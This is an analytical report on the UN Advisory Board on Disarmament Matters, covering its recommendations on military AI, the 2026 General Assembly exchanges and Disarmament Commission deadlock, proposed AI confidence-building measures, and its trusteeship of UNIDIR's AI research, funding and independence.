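The Board mostly advised states on procedure, meaning where to talk and what to study, and left the content of any rules to them. Fifteen people from rival countries may not have been able to support more than that, and one advantage of such advice is that outsiders can check whether the talks took place. The Board also considered a permanent UN body to monitor scientific developments that affect peace and security, but decided the idea needed more discussion. Another idea from 2024, a joint statement on new technologies by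 the Security Council's five permanent members, is not among the recommendations.

### Military AI in the General Assembly

The General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Smaller groups of states had already been discussing it outside the UN. That December, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject and asked the Secretary-General for a report, which came out in mid-2025. The Board built on that report in July when it recommended talks through the First Committee.

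A few months later, the Dutch delegate Kim van der Sluis proposed three days of informal exchanges open to governments, companies, academics and civil society in *UNGA 1C80*, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' statement to the First Committee. She presented the idea as a continuation of Dutch and South Korean work on the 2024 resolution and did not mention the Board. As with autonomous weapons in 2013, the Board had backed something governments were already pursuing, and it is hard to tell whether its support made a difference.

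*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that both countries opposed the proposal in the committee that November. The Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5.

The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind under UN auspices. Experts briefed participants on systems already in use, such as Maven, which American forces used to help find targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and lead to unintended escalation and more civilian deaths. Many speakers said that people, not machines, must make decisions about nuclear weapons.

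Participants did not agree on what to do. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Most participants thought more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states spend the next few months considering what the Assembly might do in the autumn.

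This partly follows the Board's recommendation. The meeting was informal, but UNODA notes that the Assembly had asked for a factual summary of it for the First Committee, the forum the Board had in mind. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum, though the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult.

### The Disarmament Commission

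The recommendation on the Disarmament Commission has fared much worse. The Commission works in three-year cycles, and its agenda for 2024 to 2026 included new technologies. Its working group on the subject held seven informal meetings in 2025 and heard from experts, according to the United Nations (2025). The Board published its advice that July, when one session of the cycle remained.

That session was due to open on 6 April 2026. *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States refused to have new technologies on the agenda and called for the working group to be removed. The United States said the Commission was the wrong forum and accused the UN of seeking "centralized governance", though it had apparently raised no objection the year before. The Commission suspended its opening meeting and moved to informal talks. Germany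 and Russia expressed regret.

Three days later, Adedeji Ebo, deputy to the UN's disarmament chief, told the delegates that the failure to complete the cycle was "a tangible loss" (Ebo, 2026, *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission*). The Commission had adopted no agenda and held no formal session, so it produced no guiding principles on new technologies.

The two recommendations met similar resistance but had different outcomes, largely because the two bodies have different rules. The Commission works by consensus, so one government was able to stop it. The Assembly can decide by majority vote, so 167 states were able to arrange talks over American and Russian objections, but a majority cannot make a military power attend them or change how it uses AI.

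### Confidence-building measures for AI

The Board's current topic suits these conditions better, because confidence-building measures do not require a treaty. In its interim report, which the United Nations published in July 2026, the Board expects measures for new technologies to remain small and non-binding in the near term. It suggests adapting some older ones:

- voluntary declarations, in which a state describes its policies or systems
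- arrangements to notify other states of incidents
- communication channels to prevent escalation
- common terms and a shared technical understanding

For AI, the Board adds common standards for testing and evaluation, regular dialogues, and help for states with less technical capacity. Under incident notification, a state whose AI-guided drone malfunctioned and crossed a border could tell the neighbouring state before it mistook the drone for an attack. This would work only if the neighbour believed the explanation, so the two states would need some contact beforehand.

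The Board names several obstacles. States would have to decide whether the measures should cover safety risks, security risks or both, whom they should apply to, and what outcomes they should prevent. AI is also harder to declare than missiles or tanks, because civilian and military systems may share the same technology and private companies develop much of it. States with little technical capacity might be unable to carry out some measures, which would create a two-tier system. Many governments also prefer other forums. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations at a summit on military AI held outside the UN in Spain in February 2026.

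Mely Caballero-Anthony, the former member who briefed the Board, said that states need confidence-building most when trust is lowest, which is also when they are least willing to cooperate. The Board responds by distinguishing trust, which takes long political effort, from confidence, which can rest on practical arrangements, such as a hotline, that work even between states that distrust each other. For nuclear weapons, the Board wants to expand crisis communications and build contacts between the people who operate the systems and those who make the decisions. It considers human decision-making especially important because of the possible link between AI and nuclear weapons.

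Members are less united on the law. Several argued in 2026 that the main problem is states' failure to comply with existing rules, rather than a shortage of rules. Thompson Chengeta, the member who specialises in law and AI, told the Board that most states favour new agreements to fill gaps in the law on AI and cyberspace, while others think existing law is enough if states apply it properly. He called compliance the foundation of every other confidence-building measure, and warned that small technical gestures could not restore trust lost over fundamental legal questions.

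A government that ignores the duty to protect civilians is unlikely to obey a new treaty on AI. But even states that mean to obey the law can disagree about how much human judgement an attack requires when software has chosen the target. In 2025 the Board asked states to assess whether they needed new rules, possibly binding ones. Its stronger emphasis on compliance in 2026 may reflect the new topic or its eight new members. The Board has left the dispute open and plans to follow it. Its final recommendations are due in June 2027. Guterres, who asked for them, leaves office at the end of 2026, so they will go to his successor.

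## How the Board oversees UNIDIR's research on AI

The Board's members serve as UNIDIR's trustees. They approve the institute's plans and budget, and leave the research to its director and staff. UNIDIR has greatly expanded its work on AI since 2014, almost entirely with donors' money. In 2026 the trustees endorsed a plan to bring the institute closer to the Office for Disarmament Affairs.

### What the trustees decide

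The General Assembly made the Board UNIDIR's trustees in 1982 and asked the members to draft the institute's statute. The United Nations (1984) reported that the Assembly sent back their first draft because budget experts found its financial provisions too vague. The Assembly approved a revised text that December by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to the United Nations catalogue.

Under the statute, which UNIDIR (1996) printed in a brochure on its work, the trustees have four main tasks:

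- They set the principles and directives for UNIDIR's activities.
- They adopt its yearly programme of work and budget.
- They approve the director's yearly report to the General Assembly.
- They review its finances and can recommend a regular-budget subvention, a yearly grant from the UN's own budget.

UNIDIR's director drafts the programme and budget, hires the staff and spends the money. The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the Board. In 2014, the Board ran the selection and sent him its recommendation. The director and staff may not take instructions from any government or other authority outside the UN. That rule does not cover pressure from inside the UN, where UNIDIR's only protection is its general status as an "autonomous institution".

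The Board also has some control over gifts. The director may accept unrestricted money or money for an activity the Board has approved, but needs the Board's consent for anything else. In practice this is a weak check on AI research, because the activities the Board approves are very broad. The 2026 programme consisted of five research programmes and two projects, and almost any study of military AI would fit under "security and technology".

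The trustees don't approve individual papers, and they could hardly do so, since they met on only two days in 2026. UNIDIR released 132 publications and held 175 events in 2025, according to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). The published accounts of the trustees' meetings in 2025 and 2026 contain much praise and no criticism of the AI research. Members may be blunter in private, but there is little sign that they have changed the direction of the research.

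### The AI programmes

In 2014, UNIDIR's project on "lethal autonomous robotics" brought together experts from outside politics to discuss current and future technology and the legal and ethical questions it raises, according to the United Nations report on the Board's work that year.

By 2025, security and technology was UNIDIR's largest programme, with 20.5 of its 77 full-time positions. It also covers cyber security. Its main work on AI, together with a monitoring project that UNIDIR's programmes share, consists of:

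- **The AI Policy Portal**, a website that maps AI policies around the world in several languages. Together with a similar site on cyber policy, it drew more than 60,000 views in 2025.
- **The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics**, which in 2024 brought together officials, policy experts, academics and people from industry.
- **The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics**, first held in 2025. More than 500 people attended in Geneva and another 6,000 online, which made it UNIDIR's best-attended event up to then.
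- **The Science and Technology Watchtower**, the shared project, which gives early warning of technical developments that could affect security.
- **The Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security**, which opened in June 2026 as the umbrella for all of UNIDIR's AI work.

The Watchtower resembles, on a small scale, the permanent UN monitoring body that the Board considered in 2025.

UNIDIR launched the Centre on 17 June 2026, the last day of the General Assembly's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. Its second conference was due to open there the next day, according to Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026). In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the security and technology programme, said the Centre would study AI agents, the effects of AI on cyber and biological security, and the risks of proliferation.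 It also plans to produce a lexicon and guidance for governments writing AI and defence strategies. Much of this continues existing work under a new name, though Persi Paoli expects the Centre to expand it. UNIDIR says it manages the Centre, with an advisory council for expert input and a forum open to governments, companies and others.

UNIDIR's accounts list contributions by donor and mostly give no purpose, so it is hard to tell who pays for each programme. Switzerland is probably an important supporter of the Centre. UNIDIR invited guests to a launch reception to hear Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, and some of the "founding partners" (UNIDIR, 2026). The Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva gave UNIDIR $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other donor except the European Union, but the accounts do not link the gift to the Centre. UNIDIR also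 held a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan before the launch (UNIDIR, 2026), but helping to host an event is weaker evidence of funding, since Pakistan had given UNIDIR only $5,000 in 2025.

### Where the money comes from

Reported figures for UNIDIR's revenue differ, but all show a fall of more than $1 million in 2025. Its director, Robin Geiss, told the trustees in January 2026 that revenue in 2025 was $12.5 million, while his later report to the General Assembly gives $12.7 million. For 2024, the Board's 2025 report gives $13.9 million and its 2026 report gives $14.3 million. The lower figure is for "donor revenue", so the higher one may include interest and other income.

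UNIDIR still spent $13.6 million that year, using money it had carried over. Donations then recovered to $13.2 million by mid-2026, up from $7.8 million by mid-2025, according to the United Nations report on the Board's work. The trustees endorsed two budgets for 2027, a baseline of $15 million and an "optimal" one of $18.5 million. Both are well above the $10.2 million in revenue that the director cautiously forecasts for 2027, when reserves would cover a gap of $4.2 million.

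The UN provides little of UNIDIR's funding. For 1985, the trustees proposed a subvention of $146,500, a third of the budget. In 2025 the subvention was about $786,500, or 6 per cent of revenue. Although UNIDIR argued for an exemption, the revised UN budget for 2026 cuts the subvention by 20 per cent, to roughly $629,000. That is less than the director and the executive officer cost in 2025, which was about $719,000.

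Shortly before the cut, the Office for Disarmament Affairs had concluded that UNIDIR needed $1.3 million more a year for five core positions. One is the head of security and technology, who leads the AI research. The trustees unanimously supported the increase in 2025, but agreed in 2026 that it was a bad time to ask for it. Donors therefore still pay for the head of security and technology.

Donors also attach conditions to their money. In 2025, they tied 44 per cent tightly to particular purposes and 49 per cent more loosely to programmes, which left 7 per cent for UNIDIR to use as it liked. The trustees may adopt a balanced programme, but donors largely decide which parts go ahead. At present this favours AI. Geiss told the trustees that a surge in demand for UNIDIR's work had made the Centre and the Watchtower possible.

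Donors can also withdraw suddenly. The United States suspended all its funding in early 2025 and later restored part of it. UNIDIR lost a net $1.3 million, abolished three positions and cut back its work on the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the United Nations report on that year. An AI project that relied on one large donor could end for the same reason.

All five permanent members of the Security Council contribute to UNIDIR, which the trustees regard as a sign of trust. However, the European Union and European governments other than Russia's provided more than four fifths of voluntary contributions in 2025. The United States, Russia and China together gave about $270,000, and UNIDIR refunded $300,000 to the United States. The leading military powers therefore have little financial leverage over the AI research, but they could also more easily dismiss it as a European project.

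Microsoft gave $250,000, nearly as much as those three countries combined. UNIDIR has also proposed a framework for how companies should behave when developing military AI, so it takes money from an industry whose conduct it wants to shape. But it needs companies' knowledge, and Microsoft's gift was only about 2 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue. Donors of any kind are more likely to influence which subjects UNIDIR studies than what it concludes. For example, a company might pay for work on testing standards but not for a study of whether it should sell to armies.

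### Independence and the UN80 reform

In 2013 the trustees objected to a merger plan that threatened UNIDIR's separate status. The question returned in 2025 with UN80, the Secretary-General's programme to make the UN cheaper and more efficient. Its task force had grouped UNIDIR with the UN's other research and training bodies. The trustees warned that merging these bodies would do harm, arguing that UNIDIR's subject was unusually sensitive and that the institute needed autonomy to respond quickly to governments' needs.

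That September Guterres proposed instead to consolidate UNIDIR into the Office for Disarmament Affairs. He promised that "research independence will be fully respected". The Office and UNIDIR set up a joint task force in January 2026, and in June Geiss and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, together presented its recommendations to the trustees. The two bodies would plan research and policy work jointly, share more operational support and coordinate their public communications. They would start with coordination and pilot projects in 2026 and 2027, and move towards "a more integrated model" from 2028.

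The trustees endorsed the recommendations as "a practical and feasible way forward". They stressed that the changes must respect the statute and UNIDIR's independence, but they attached no formal conditions, such as a veto over joint plans or a review before 2028. The endorsement is broadly consistent with their position in 2025, when they opposed a merger with other research institutes but praised UNIDIR's close cooperation with the Office. The plan they accepted is also milder than the consolidation Guterres had proposed.

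There is a reasonable case for the plan. UNIDIR is small and short of unrestricted money, so shared services could leave more money for research. Its findings might also reach diplomats sooner if the officials who support negotiations knew about upcoming research. The statute requires a "close relationship" with the UN's disarmament department. Because the subvention was shrinking, refusing to cooperate could also have left UNIDIR with fewer allies inside the UN.

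The main objection is that joint planning gives officials a say in what researchers study. The Office has to work with every government, including those that object to UN discussion of military AI, and it may prefer to avoid a study that embarrasses one of them. Researchers could learn which proposals their colleagues find awkward and avoid them, without anyone censoring a paper. Governments that distrust the UN Secretariat might also distrust UNIDIR's research. The promised savings are uncertain. In 2014 the trustees complained that the UN imposed administrative burdens on UNIDIR without equivalent benefits, and that inflexible rules made donations hard to obtain and use.

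The trustees are not well placed to resist such pressure, because the Secretary-General, who proposed the consolidation, appoints them, and the Office supplies the Board's secretary. The General Assembly is a stronger safeguard, because only it can amend the statute, and in 2024 it stressed by consensus the importance of a stand-alone, autonomous UNIDIR. Ending that status outright would presumably need the Assembly's approval, but coordination that gradually narrows UNIDIR's choices would not. UNIDIR's autonomy therefore depends heavily on what "more integrated" turns out to mean in 2028.

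### Adviser and institute

UNIDIR also influences the advice of the Board that governs it. It helped design the foresight exercise of 2024 and 2025, and its director is a member of the Board. In 2026 Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR briefed the members on confidence-building measures for military AI, and her colleagues briefed them, in their role as trustees, on AI agents.

The Board gains a lot from UNIDIR's research because the institute's staff follow AI full-time. Puscas, for instance, drew on experience with cyber, space and biological security, and on surveys of governments about which measures they might accept. Board members could not have gathered that information themselves between sessions.

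But the Board also has an interest in UNIDIR's success. In 2025 it recommended that states "request and resource" UNIDIR to build a database of good practices on new technologies. The Board's members were also responsible for UNIDIR's finances. The preceding recommendation asked for resources for the Office for Disarmament Affairs, which had also helped design the exercise. UNIDIR is a sensible choice for the database, since it already runs similar websites, but the Board's report doesn't discuss any alternative.

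A less visible risk is that the Board hears too narrow a range of views on AI. Its programme on science and technology included briefings from researchers in China, Russia, Australia and the United States, among others. But of the eight invited briefers listed in the 2026 report, only Puscas spoke specifically about AI, though Thompson Chengeta also presented on it as a Board member. UNIDIR's ideas can also reach the Board indirectly. UNIDIR's 2025 conference helped participants prepare their submissions for the Secretary-General's report on military AI, and the Board then based a recommendation on that report.

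On balance, the arrangement probably improves the Board's advice. The conflict of interest is modest, because the advice isn't binding and the Board describes its role as trustee in the same reports. The Board also shares financial oversight with a UN budget committee, which comments on UNIDIR's plans before the Board adopts them. The statute has no rule on conflicts between the Board's two roles, but the members could adopt simple rules. The director could leave the room when they discuss UNIDIR's funding, and they could invite at least one AI specialist from outside UNIDIR whenever it briefs them on AI.
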